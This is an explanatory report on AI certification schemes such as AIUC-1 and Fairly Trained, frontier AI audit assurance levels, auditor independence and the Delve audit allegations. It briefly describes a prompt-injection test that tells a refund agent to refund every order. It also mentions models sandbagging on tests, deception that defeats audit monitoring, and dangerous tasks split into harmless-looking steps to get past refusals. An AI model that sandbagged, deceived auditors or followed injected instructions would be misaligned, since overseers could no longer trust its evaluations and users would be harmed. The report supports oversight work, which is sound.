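IEEE, an international association of engineers that publishes technical standards, runs a certification programme called CertifAIEd. It assesses AI products on transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. A company first compares its product with the criteria, and then an IEEE-authorised assessor evaluates it. A product that passes may carry the CertifAIEd mark.

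Suppose a city wants the mark for a system that ranks applications for social housing. The assessor might test transparency by checking whether applicants can find out why the system ranked them low, and accountability by checking whether a named official can overrule the ranking. The assessor might also compare the system's errors for different groups of applicants, and ask who can read the applications and when the city deletes them.

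Some of these checks have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the city deletes the files on time. Others require judgment, and two competent assessors could disagree about whether an explanation is clear enough for an applicant to use.

The mark reveals little about how an assessor made such decisions. IEEE's public example is Vienna, whose deputy director general, Peter Weinelt, says in an endorsement that the city relied on international expertise "and had our program ethically certified". He doesn't name the program or give any results there, so a resident learns that it passed, but not what the assessor tested or how close it came to failing.

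IEEE also certifies people who take a course in its method and pass an exam. Those who go on to train as lead assessors can license a separate "Assessed by" logo. If a company's ethics manager holds the professional certificate, a buyer can tell that one employee understands the method, but not that anyone has applied it to the product.

### Fairly Trained and consent for training data

Fairly Trained, a non-profit that the composer and former Stability AI executive Ed Newton-Rex founded in January 2024, checks only whether a developer had permission to use its training data. The developer may use material that it owns or has licensed from the rights holder, and material that is in the public domain or under a suitable open licence. A developer that relies on an exception to copyright, such as "fair use" in American law, can't get the certificate.

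Most of the first nine companies that Fairly Trained certified made music generators. In March 2024 it certified its first large language model, KL3M, which 273 Ventures had built for legal work.

The criterion is easy to state and mostly factual, but the applicant supplies the evidence. A reviewer who reads a list of licensed datasets can't easily tell whether the developer left one out. The criterion also requires a judgement about whose permission counts. For example, a record label may own the rights to a song and license it for training without asking the musicians who played on it.

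### How AIUC-1 tests AI agents

AI agents answer questions and also take actions, such as issuing a refund or changing a booking. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to provide insurance, audits and certification for agents (Fortune, 2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. The requirements are supported by 130 controls. Half of the controls are mandatory and the rest depend on what the agent can do, according to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, an explainer from ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate.

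An online shop might have an agent that can look up orders and issue refunds. A tester could send it an email with a hidden instruction to refund every order, an attack known as prompt injection. The tester might also ask for another customer's address, or about a discount that doesn't exist to see whether the agent invents the terms. AIUC models its tests on real incidents. In a well-known case of this kind, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada in 2024 to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

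AIUC-1 certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), written by a manager at Schellman, one of the scheme's auditors. AIUC identifies gaps in a company's safeguards, helps the company close them, and then tests its AI agent in production. An auditor then examines the evidence. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter and may update the standard just as often. This is much faster than the three-year cycle of ISO/IEC 42001, but a company could still replace the model behind its agent between tests.

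ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) obtained certification for an agent that interviews its employees by voice to collect their expertise, and reports more than 900 tests. KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli told CFO Dive that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities, but that certification "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks".

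If an agent passed all of 900 randomly chosen tests, we could be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 300 attempts. With 5,835 passes, the limit would be about once in 1,900, so an agent that held a million conversations a year could still fail in about 500 of them. AIUC's testers deliberately pick hard cases instead of sampling at random, so the failure rate in ordinary use may be much lower. But attackers pick hard cases too, and they can keep trying new ones. The number of tests also doesn't show how many the agent passed, so a buyer should ask for the pass rates that AIUC's evaluation produces for each category of risk.

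Other holders include the coding companies Cursor and Lovable. BlackLine, which sells software to finance departments, announced its certification in November 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Many of these companies build their products on frontier developers' models. The certificates cover the agent and its safeguards, so they provide little information about what the underlying model could do without those safeguards.

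A company can get certified quickly if it builds on a platform that is already certified. Limebear writes that ElevenLabs customers start with up to 75% of the requirements met. The Italian property website Immobiliare.it certified its voice agent in four weeks, and its engineers spent less than two hours setting up the tests. ElevenLabs had presumably done most of the work already. But certification that took Immobiliare.it so little effort probably didn't change much about how the company operates.

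The vendor also has a lot of control over the scope. The security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. Zeltser also warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society areas, where the criteria depend on judgement. The society area covers the use of an agent for cyberattacks or catastrophic harm, which are the dangers that frontier AI frameworks focus on.

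### Insurance as a consequence of failure

According to Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*, ElevenLabs says its test results led insurers to offer a policy that covers the actions of agents its customers deploy. ElevenLabs's example is an agent that gives a customer incorrect information.

A certificate is useful to insurers because they, like buyers, can't easily see how good an agent is. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, explains that certification helps an insurer sort applications and decide which controls to verify. After a loss, the insurer may also have grounds to refuse the claim if the company has let its certificate lapse, as already happens with information security certificates in cyber insurance.

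A company that neglects its safeguards could lose its insurance and have to pay for the next accident itself. Most voluntary certificates have no such consequence. UL, originally Underwriters Laboratories, is an encouraging precedent. It began in 1894 with money from fire insurers who wanted to know which electrical equipment was likely to burn buildings down.

Insurance creates less pressure when harm doesn't lead to a claim. An insurer will care about an agent that gives away refunds, because the shop will claim the money back. It has less reason to care about an agent that gives slightly worse service to people with strong accents if few notice and none sue. Policies also limit how much an insurer has to pay, so its losses stop growing at that limit even if the damage to the public continues to grow.

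### One company in several roles

Zeltser's most serious criticism is of AIUC's business, which writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance they make possible. AIUC also accredits the auditors, which separate national bodies do in the ISO system. According to Sigman, AIUC's team also helps applicants fix problems before their tests, which the rules for ISO/IEC 42001 auditors forbid.

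AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents failed. This argument is more convincing the more of the loss they would bear. ElevenLabs says "leading insurers" offer its policy, which suggests that other companies carry at least part of the risk. Those insurers may be a better safeguard than AIUC's own exposure, since they have money at stake but don't sell the certificates.

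Established auditors also take part in AIUC-1 certification. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI examines an applicant's governance, policies and operational controls; it also certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001. BSI's review makes it harder for AIUC to approve a company that has no real safeguards. But AIUC still runs the adversarial tests, which are the main reason to prefer AIUC-1 to a management certificate.

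In October 2026 the scheme gained a more established partner, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The AICPA is responsible for SOC 2, a type of report in which an accountant examines how a service company protects its customers' data. Many large companies already ask their software suppliers for one. Desai (2026) explains in *Schellman CEO* that the new joint offering pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and its quarterly tests. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such audits, but also warns that better methods don't make the people who apply them independent or competent.

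The two halves fit together well. An accountant can check whether a company restricts access to its customer database, and AIUC can check whether someone can talk the company's agent into revealing what is in it. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the two organizations call the result the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Even if they are right, the review covers risk to the business, which isn't the same as risk to the public.

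It is too early to know how well the arrangement works. Journal of Accountancy reports that it is still in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027. The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and taking comments until mid-January, so the accounting half of the arrangement may change soon after the launch.

### HITRUST and the state-backed schemes

HITRUST's AI certificate covers only security and draws on 44 controls. HITRUST reviews its assessors' work centrally, which should make certificates from different assessors easier to compare. A company adds the AI certificate to one of HITRUST's general security certificates, and it lasts one or two years depending on the general certificate.

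HITRUST advertises that 99.62% of the environments it has certified were free of breaches. That figure covers its certificates in general, so it isn't evidence about AI systems. It also includes no comparison with similar uncertified companies, and companies that volunteer for a demanding security assessment may well have been safer to begin with.

Singapore's government introduced its AI Verify toolkit in 2022 and released it as open-source software a year later. Companies use it to test their own systems and produce a report. They answer questions about their processes for 11 principles and run technical tests for fairness, robustness and explainability. The toolkit has no pass mark, and the government chose not to award a certificate. The toolkit's makers state that it does not set ethical standards or guarantee that a system is safe.

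Singapore's original tests were meant for systems that classify or predict, such as a model for approving loans. The country has since added tools for language models. In 2025 it ran a pilot that matched 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that used generative AI, which partly addressed the problem of companies testing themselves.

South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards and testing organisation with government backing, has certified the trustworthiness of AI products since late 2023. Its criteria cover a product's life from planning and data collection to operation. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, encourages developers of "high-impact" AI to seek verification or certification before launch and directs public bodies to give preference to products that have it. The certificate may therefore help a Korean company win government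 contracts, whereas a Singaporean company with an AI Verify report still has to persuade each customer that the results are good enough.

### What tests found in an emotion recognition system

Certification results are usually confidential, so it is hard to see what a scheme would catch. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes the whole certification process for one small system from RIOT, an art installation that shows a film and changes the story according to the emotion on the viewer's face.

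The researchers used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is a long questionnaire about six aspects of an AI system, and they applied the parts on reliability and fairness. Nobody maintained the original software any more, so they first rebuilt it from its documentation.

The original documents reported how often the system was right. The rebuilt model recognised the correct one of four emotions (anger, fear, calm and surprise) in about 54% of images, roughly twice the rate of random guessing. But when the researchers examined its outputs, they found that its confidence in its answers was only about 27%. A model that could not tell the emotions apart would give each one 25%. The entropy of the outputs, a measure of uncertainty, was 1.38, and the maximum for four options is 1.39.

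In practice, the installation couldn't tell a clear expression from an ambiguous one. It might correctly choose "fear" for an obviously frightened viewer, but with almost the same confidence as when it was guessing. The accuracy figure in the documents was correct but didn't show this.

The low confidence may partly reflect the training method, which rewarded the model for getting the pattern of its four outputs right but didn't require the outputs to work as probabilities. An engineer could perhaps have corrected that without making the model any better at reading faces. A reviewer who had only the accuracy figure would not have known to ask about the model's confidence.

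The researchers also found, when they worked through the fairness questions, that the training images came with no information on age, sex or race, so nobody could have checked whether the system worked equally well for different people. They used software to estimate these attributes and found that most of the faces were white and middle-aged.

They then built a larger model and trained it on more varied images. It was right 68% of the time, though on a different mix of images, and its confidence rose to 79%. If that is an average over all its answers, the new model is somewhat too sure of itself. Its accuracy by group was as follows:

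| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Women | 70% |
| Men | 66% |
| White people | nearly 70% |
| Asian people | 67% |
| African American people | 62% |
| People aged 70 and over | 46% |

The researchers concluded that the system met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. They considered the differences by sex and race acceptable. Accuracy was low for people over 70, and they couldn't find more training images of this group, but they passed the system because older people weren't the installation's main audience. They acknowledged that this problem would have to be solved before the system was put to other uses.

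This was a self-assessment, and an outsider might have been less forgiving about the oldest viewers. The researchers also lacked time for other parts of the catalogue, including some where they had judged the risk to be just as high. But the questionnaire led them to improve the system, and they published enough detail for others to disagree with them, which a certification mark on the gallery wall would not have allowed.

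### What a certificate can mean by "ethical"

Certifying that an AI system is ethical means turning a broad idea into something an assessor can check. Agarwal and Nene describe narrowing the idea in steps. A law requires AI to be fair, a standard defines fairness for a kind of system, a procedure sets out how to measure it, and someone builds a tool to measure it. An assessor can then certify the system. India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government body, published a standard in 2023 that covers several of these steps and includes a method for rating the fairness of AI systems.

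Each step that makes the claim easier to check also leaves something out. Fairly Trained can establish that a developer licensed its data, but a music generator trained entirely on licensed songs may still put composers out of work or help someone imitate a singer without permission. This isn't a flaw in the certificate, which covers only consent, but the name "Fairly Trained" may lead customers to think that everything about the model is fair.

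A broad certificate avoids this problem but depends more on the assessor's judgement. In the emotion recognition study, measuring the model's accuracy for people over 70 was a technical task, but deciding that 46% was good enough for an art installation was a judgement. The same model could easily be moved to a setting where that judgement would be wrong, such as a care home that used it to notice when residents were frightened.

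Good scores also don't show whether anyone should use a system at all. Since February 2025 the EU has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban would apply even to a model that recognised every expression perfectly, because the objection is to employers and teachers monitoring people's emotions.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certificates to require independent evidence that a system does good in the real world, in addition to covering process and harm. They compare this with cars, which we trust for how they perform on the road as well as how they are built. For many AI products, such evidence would be far more informative than a review of documents. For example, a hospital cares whether a sepsis warning system saves lives, and a scheme could require evidence that it does.

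But evidence of benefit takes time to collect, and it depends on how each customer uses the product. An assessor would also still have to judge whether the months of work that a hiring tool saves an employer make up for giving applicants no chance to explain a gap in their careers.

There is a case for letting assessors make such decisions. If schemes certified only what they could measure precisely, companies could choose the measurements that made them look good, and nobody would look at the product as a whole. Research ethics committees routinely make difficult judgements about experiments, and few people would replace them with a checklist.

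An ethics certificate would be more useful if it separated measurements from judgements and gave the reasons for both. The certificate for the emotion recognition system would then list its accuracy for each age group, give the assessor's reasons for accepting 46% for the oldest group, and state which use that decision applied to. A care home could look at the same figure and decide not to buy the system.

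## What makes an AI auditor's findings trustworthy

A certificate is informative only if companies that fall short of the standard usually fail to get one. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 companies apply for a certificate, half of them meet the standard, and 95% of those pass the audit, which makes 475 deserved certificates. If a strict auditor also passes 10% of the companies that fall short, it issues 50 undeserved certificates, and a certified company has a 90% chance of meeting the standard (475 out of 525). If a lenient auditor passes 80% of them, it issues 400 undeserved certificates, and the chance is only 54% (475 out of 875).

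This is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(meets the standard | passes) = P(passes | meets the standard) × P(meets the standard) ÷ P(passes)

A buyer who knew only that half of all applicants meet the standard would put any one applicant's chance of meeting it at 50%, and the lenient auditor's certificate raises that chance by only four percentage points.

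In practice the lenient auditor's certificate may be worth even less, because companies choose their auditors. A company that meets the standard has a 95% chance of passing with either auditor, so it has little reason to care which one it hires, while a company that falls short has reason to prefer the lenient one. If only 20% of the lenient auditor's applicants meet the standard, a company it certifies has a 23% chance of meeting the standard.

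A company that falls short can pass an audit because the auditor missed the problem or had a reason to keep quiet about it. With deeper access, auditors miss fewer problems, and independence makes them more likely to report the ones they find.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) divides audits of frontier developers into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level describes how confident the auditor can be in a conclusion, whether it is favorable to the company or not. For example, an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor.

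The levels depend mostly on how much access the auditor has. With black-box access, an auditor can send a model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of what happens inside the model, and white-box access includes the weights and all other information about how the company built the model.

| Level | Access | Duration | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | Rough cost |
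|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the documents | Anything the company conceals; staff who don't do what the documents describe | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of logs, records of decisions, staff interviews | Months at least | Sloppy safety practices; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
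| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several years | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Sophisticated deception that defeats the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Full access for several separate teams, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

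Suppose a developer reports that its new model can't give criminals much help with cyberattacks, and that it tested the model thoroughly before release. At AAL-1, an auditor can spend three weeks trying to get such help from the model, but largely has to rely on the company's account of how it did its own tests.

At AAL-2, the auditor can repeat some of those tests, ask staff how the company decided to release the model, and check that customers are getting the version the company tested. The auditor can also look for signs of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Access to the model's internals helps because its answers alone may not show whether it could have done better.

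At AAL-3, the auditor also checks how the company uses its computing power. If a company owns 100,000 AI chips and its records account for only 80,000, the rest may be idle or training a model the company hasn't disclosed to the auditor. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that the company is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

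In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues rated the best existing practice at AAL-1. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought that, with enough investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they were unsure about both.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, so they could benefit if developers bought more audits. Their cost estimates are also very uncertain. But even the highest are small for a company that trains frontier models, so money is probably not the main obstacle to AAL-2 at the largest developers.

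A bigger obstacle is that developers decide how much to show. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, describes its members as choosing when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them (*FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments*, 2025). Some developers have since become more open to outside scrutiny. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" to check whether the companies keep their safety commitments (Rubio-Licht, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026). Such access could let auditors go well beyond AAL-1, but a company that grants it voluntarily can also withdraw it.

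### How an accurate audit can mislead

An auditor can be right about everything in an audit and still leave readers with the wrong impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error* and describe four ways it can happen:

- **The auditor examines the wrong system.** An excellent report on Tarnbrook's tool for doctors would reveal nothing about the larger model in its research laboratory.
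- **The system changes.** A company can keep the same model but connect it to the internet or loosen a filter, and the old test results no longer apply.
- **Safe parts make an unsafe whole.** A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat window may carry out the same task when another program splits it into harmless-looking steps.
- **The weak point is elsewhere.** A company may protect its public service well but leave the weights badly guarded, and a thief who takes the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards.

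For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They also want every audit report to state its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true. For example, a report on a chatbot could lapse when the company gives the chatbot access to users' email.

### Can developers open their laboratories safely?

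The main objection to giving auditors deep access is that it could help the wrong people get hold of a dangerous model. Every auditor who can reach a model's weights is another person for a foreign intelligence service to hack, bribe or recruit. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to restrict access, but a developer with something to hide could give the same reason.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, set up a taskforce on this problem with support from Google. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), the taskforce's report, draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers. It covers private evaluators' access to closed models, but not access for government regulators.

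The taskforce identified seven risks. Some are attacks on the model, such as stealing it, tampering with it, getting around its safeguards, or using its outputs to build an imitation. Others come from carelessness, such as an auditor accidentally exposing data, losing a password, or still having a working login months after the audit.

The report matches safeguards to the type of access. It pairs six types of access, from sending questions to a model to using the company's computing infrastructure, with the seven risks and rates the danger of each pair. It then proposes technical, procedural and contractual safeguards and assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both. These safeguards follow familiar security principles, such as giving people only the access they need and ending it when the work is done.

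An auditor who wants to know how a model behaves without its filters must be able to test that version, but doesn't need a copy of the weights. The auditor could work in the developer's building, on a laptop the developer supplies, with a login that expires on the last day of the audit. Companies already do something similar in mergers, when a small team from the buyer examines the seller's secrets in a closed room. Brundage and colleagues add that the developer shouldn't be able to watch the tests and prepare its next model for them.

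This is a good answer for AAL-1 and AAL-2, where the auditor knows roughly what to examine. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, so outside testing is practical on a fairly large scale. It is harder to see how the answer would work for AAL-3, because an auditor looking for concealment needs the authority to examine anything, while the security principle is to give each person as little access as possible. A developer that decides what the auditor needs to see could withhold the records that matter.

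New technology may ease this conflict. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial with Anthropic and the AI Security Institute that used secure hardware to protect both the model and the tests, so neither side had to reveal its secrets. So far the trial has involved only small systems that aren't in commercial use.

Thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers, so a laboratory isn't secure just because it keeps auditors out. A good auditor might find a weakness before another thief uses it.

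### When the company chooses and pays its auditor

Auditors with perfect access can still write misleading reports if honest ones would lose them business. Many organisations that assess AI are small, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that they can become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

Evaluators can also depend on AI developers for access to their models. If an evaluator's reputation rests on testing new models before release, a developer can punish it for a harsh report by not inviting it back. A member of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, commented on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that losing its official relationships with developers would be "a bummer" but wouldn't threaten Redwood's existence. Evaluators that do little besides pre-release testing are in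 a weaker position because they have less other work to fall back on.

The best evidence on what such dependence does to auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half for a new set of rules, which ran for two years:

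1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so the plants no longer paid them.
3. Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. These repeat visits are called *back-checks*.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks more closely earned more.

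Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, but the back-checks showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

The old audits were therefore almost worthless as evidence. On these figures, 41 of every 100 plants complied with the particulate limit, but 93 received a clean report. Even if all seven bad reports were correct, only 41 of the 93 plants with clean reports, or 44%, complied. A clean report raised the chance of compliance from 41% to at most 44%, so it was even less useful than the lenient auditor's certificate in the invented example.

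Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules. The problem was therefore mostly the incentives, not a few dishonest auditors whom the regulator could have replaced.

The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, roughly enough to move a plant from the median to the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator if it learned how much they polluted. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its regular audits in 2015.

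The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the plants got them all together. If the back-checks accounted for most of the effect, AI developers could perhaps go on paying their auditors as long as someone repeated a sample of the tests. But back-checks alone would achieve much less if the payments were the main problem.

Smoke is also easier to audit than AI because a second inspector can put a probe in the same chimney and get a similar number. A second AI auditor can likewise repeat a test of whether a model writes working attack code, but would find it much harder to check a conclusion such as "the company takes safety seriously".

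### The Delve allegations

A dispute that began in 2026 suggests software companies could have the same problem as Gujarat's factories. Delve is an American start-up that helps companies get through security audits. Its customers fill in forms and upload evidence on its platform, and an outside audit firm signs the final report.

In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026), an anonymous customer of the company Delve, accuses it of writing the auditors' conclusions itself and using firms that signed them without a real examination. The accusation covers SOC 2 reports and certificates for ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. DeepDelver and several other customers analysed 575 leaked files, comprising 494 SOC 2 reports and 81 ISO 27001 forms.

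Of the 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contained the same sentence about security software, and 492 contained another identical sentence, including its grammatical mistake. Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had described its own systems.

Each of 259 reports was supposed to show how well a company's security had worked over about three months. In every one, the auditor could not test certain safeguards because the company had had no security incident, no significant change in staff roles and no departing customer.

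Delve denies generating reports. It calls itself an "automation platform" that provides templates to independent, accredited auditors, according to the consultancy DevelopmentCorporate. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates.

Templates could explain why hundreds of reports describe the same safeguards and tests in the same words, but they are a less convincing explanation for identical results. Even if each company had a 99% chance of keeping all its customers for three months, the chance that all 259 did would be only about 7%. With a 90% chance each, it would be less than one in a hundred billion.

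DeepDelver is an anonymous and openly hostile source, and many of the leaked files were drafts. DeepDelver compared some of them with the signed versions and found no difference in the text, but that doesn't show what the auditors did before signing. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, later cut ties with the company, and that a class action followed. Neither event establishes that the allegations are true.

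The leaked files did not include AI certificates. But Delve's product listing on AWS also advertised help with ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI framework, so companies could use the same platform to prepare for an AI audit.

If the allegations are correct, the market did little to expose the problem. DeepDelver's company doubted the process but accepted it, partly because well-known companies used Delve and partly because it wanted to finish quickly. Delve had also cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations and added ISO 27001 at no extra charge. A company that needs a report to close a sale has little reason to complain that the audit was too easy. Its customers have a reason to care, but they see only the finished report. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may also face legal consequences.

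According to DeepDelver, the investigation started after hundreds of customers learned by email that their reports had leaked. Back-checks would have been more reliable than relying on a leak. If someone had re-examined one report in five, as the researchers did with auditors' readings in Gujarat, the identical results in 259 reports would have been hard to miss.

### What the White House accord leaves open

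The White House accord calls for external auditors, but Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, points out that it doesn't specify who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.

An outsider who knows only that two AI companies each hired an external auditor can't tell which audit to believe. One auditor might have helped design the company's safety controls and had two weeks of black-box access to a single model, while the other might have no other business in the industry and have had six months and access to the company's records.

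Desai wants auditors to have minimum qualifications, disclose their commercial relationships, explain their methods and submit to independent review. Auditors also need the freedom to report bad findings even when the developer disputes them. Schellman would probably benefit from these rules, but they are sensible anyway.

Gujarat's experience suggests that qualifications and disclosure won't be enough. The state already required auditors to employ qualified staff and limited how many years in a row they could audit the same plant. Everyone also knew that the plants paid them. The auditors could measure smoke correctly, and did so when their incentives changed.

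According to Rubio-Licht, Elon Musk has proposed that AI companies, including leading Chinese ones, test one another's models before release. A rival has a stronger reason than a hired auditor to look hard for faults, but it also has a reason to exaggerate them and to learn what it can about the model. Two rivals that test each other's models every few months might also decide to go easy on each other because both would benefit.

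### Separating auditors from the companies they audit

Some proposals for AI come close to the Gujarat system. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies.

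| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | Nobody routinely |
| Gujarat, new rules | Random assignment | A central pool | Independent staff, through back-checks |
| White House accord | The AI company | The AI company | The accord names nobody |
| Proposed federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Participating companies, through pooled fees | The clearinghouse, under government oversight |
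| AAL-3 | Brundage and colleagues don't specify | Someone other than the AI company | An oversight body that sees the full reports |

Brundage and colleagues require outside payment only from AAL-3 upward. At AAL-1, an auditor has to disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, the auditor also needs accreditation, income from a range of clients, and a waiting period before staff move between auditing and the industry. The two levels they recommend for now would therefore let a developer pay its own auditor. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The results from Gujarat are a good reason to start with AAL-1, where the auditor relies on the company's word and so has the least protection against a misleading answer.

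The clearinghouse's biggest weakness is that joining would be voluntary. In Gujarat the audits were compulsory, so a plant could not escape a strict auditor by leaving the scheme. An AI company that expected a bad report might stay outside the clearinghouse and hire its own auditor. Customers or regulators would then have to treat the company's absence as a warning.

Random assignment would also be harder for frontier AI than for factories, because few organisations can test a frontier model well, whereas Gujarat had many auditors who could measure smoke. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* names skills and access to information among the main problems for the country's AI assurance market. If the clearinghouse had only five suitable auditors, most of them would soon have seen the secrets of most of the large developers, which would increase the security risks that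 worried the RUSI taskforce.

An auditor who stays with one company also learns how it works. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) argues for assessment that runs throughout development and helps the company improve, rather than audits that come afterwards and tend to be more punitive. But an auditor who helps fix a system will find it awkward to report later that the fix failed. A reasonable compromise would be for one team to work closely with the developer for several years, and for the clearinghouse to send a different team to repeat some of the first team's tests.

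Such back-checks would need less political agreement than a new system of payment. The accord's signatories could start in 2027 by letting a second auditor, whom they neither choose nor pay, repeat a random sample of the first one's tests. The second auditor would need access to the same version of the model, so the developer would have to keep a copy of it and the original settings.

### What happens after the auditor finds a problem

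The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights organisation, thinks independence and access are only part of what an audit needs. Miranda Bogen, who directs its AI Governance Lab and used to work on responsible AI at Meta, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen names four:

- **Standards for measurement.** Without these, two auditors can test the same model for the same danger and reach results that nobody can compare.
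- **A way to tell outsiders about failed checks.** A hospital that uses a model may need to know that it failed a safety test, even if the developer would prefer to fix the problem quietly.
- **A duty to fix deficiencies.** Otherwise a company can pay for an honest report and ignore it.
- **Clear responsibilities.** Someone in particular has to act on each finding, or the audit may become what Bogen calls a "checkbox exercise".

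What gets audited matters too. In CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), Bogen and two colleagues warn that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. They cite New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

Industry proposals for AI audits mostly concern catastrophic risks, and CDT worries that they will miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). An auditor who spends three months testing whether a model could help build a weapon may have no time to check whether it rejects older job applicants. Auditing both properly would cost more, and CDT also warns of "regulatory moats", rules that protect large companies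 because smaller competitors can't afford to follow them. Pooled fees could help if the clearinghouse charged companies according to their size.

The accord's internal teams and board committees meet some of Bogen's conditions on paper. But an auditor could report that a new model's controls don't work, and the company could dispute the finding and release the model anyway. The accord sets no deadline for fixing the controls and doesn't specify whom the auditor may tell if the board does nothing.

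## How voluntary standards and audits gain legal force

A developer that signs the White House accord and then ignores its auditor breaks no law. Legislators can give voluntary standards and audits legal force without writing the technical rules themselves. The EU presumes that companies following certain standards comply with the AI Act. California can penalise a frontier developer for breaking its own published framework, and Illinois will require such developers to hire auditors. Courts can hold a company to what it told customers about safety, and buyers and insurers can write standards into their contracts.

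### Presumption of conformity in the EU

Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, once the Official Journal has cited a harmonised standard, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. A provider may use another method, but must then show that the method satisfies the Act. The standard stays voluntary, but for most companies following it will cost less than defending an alternative to a regulator.

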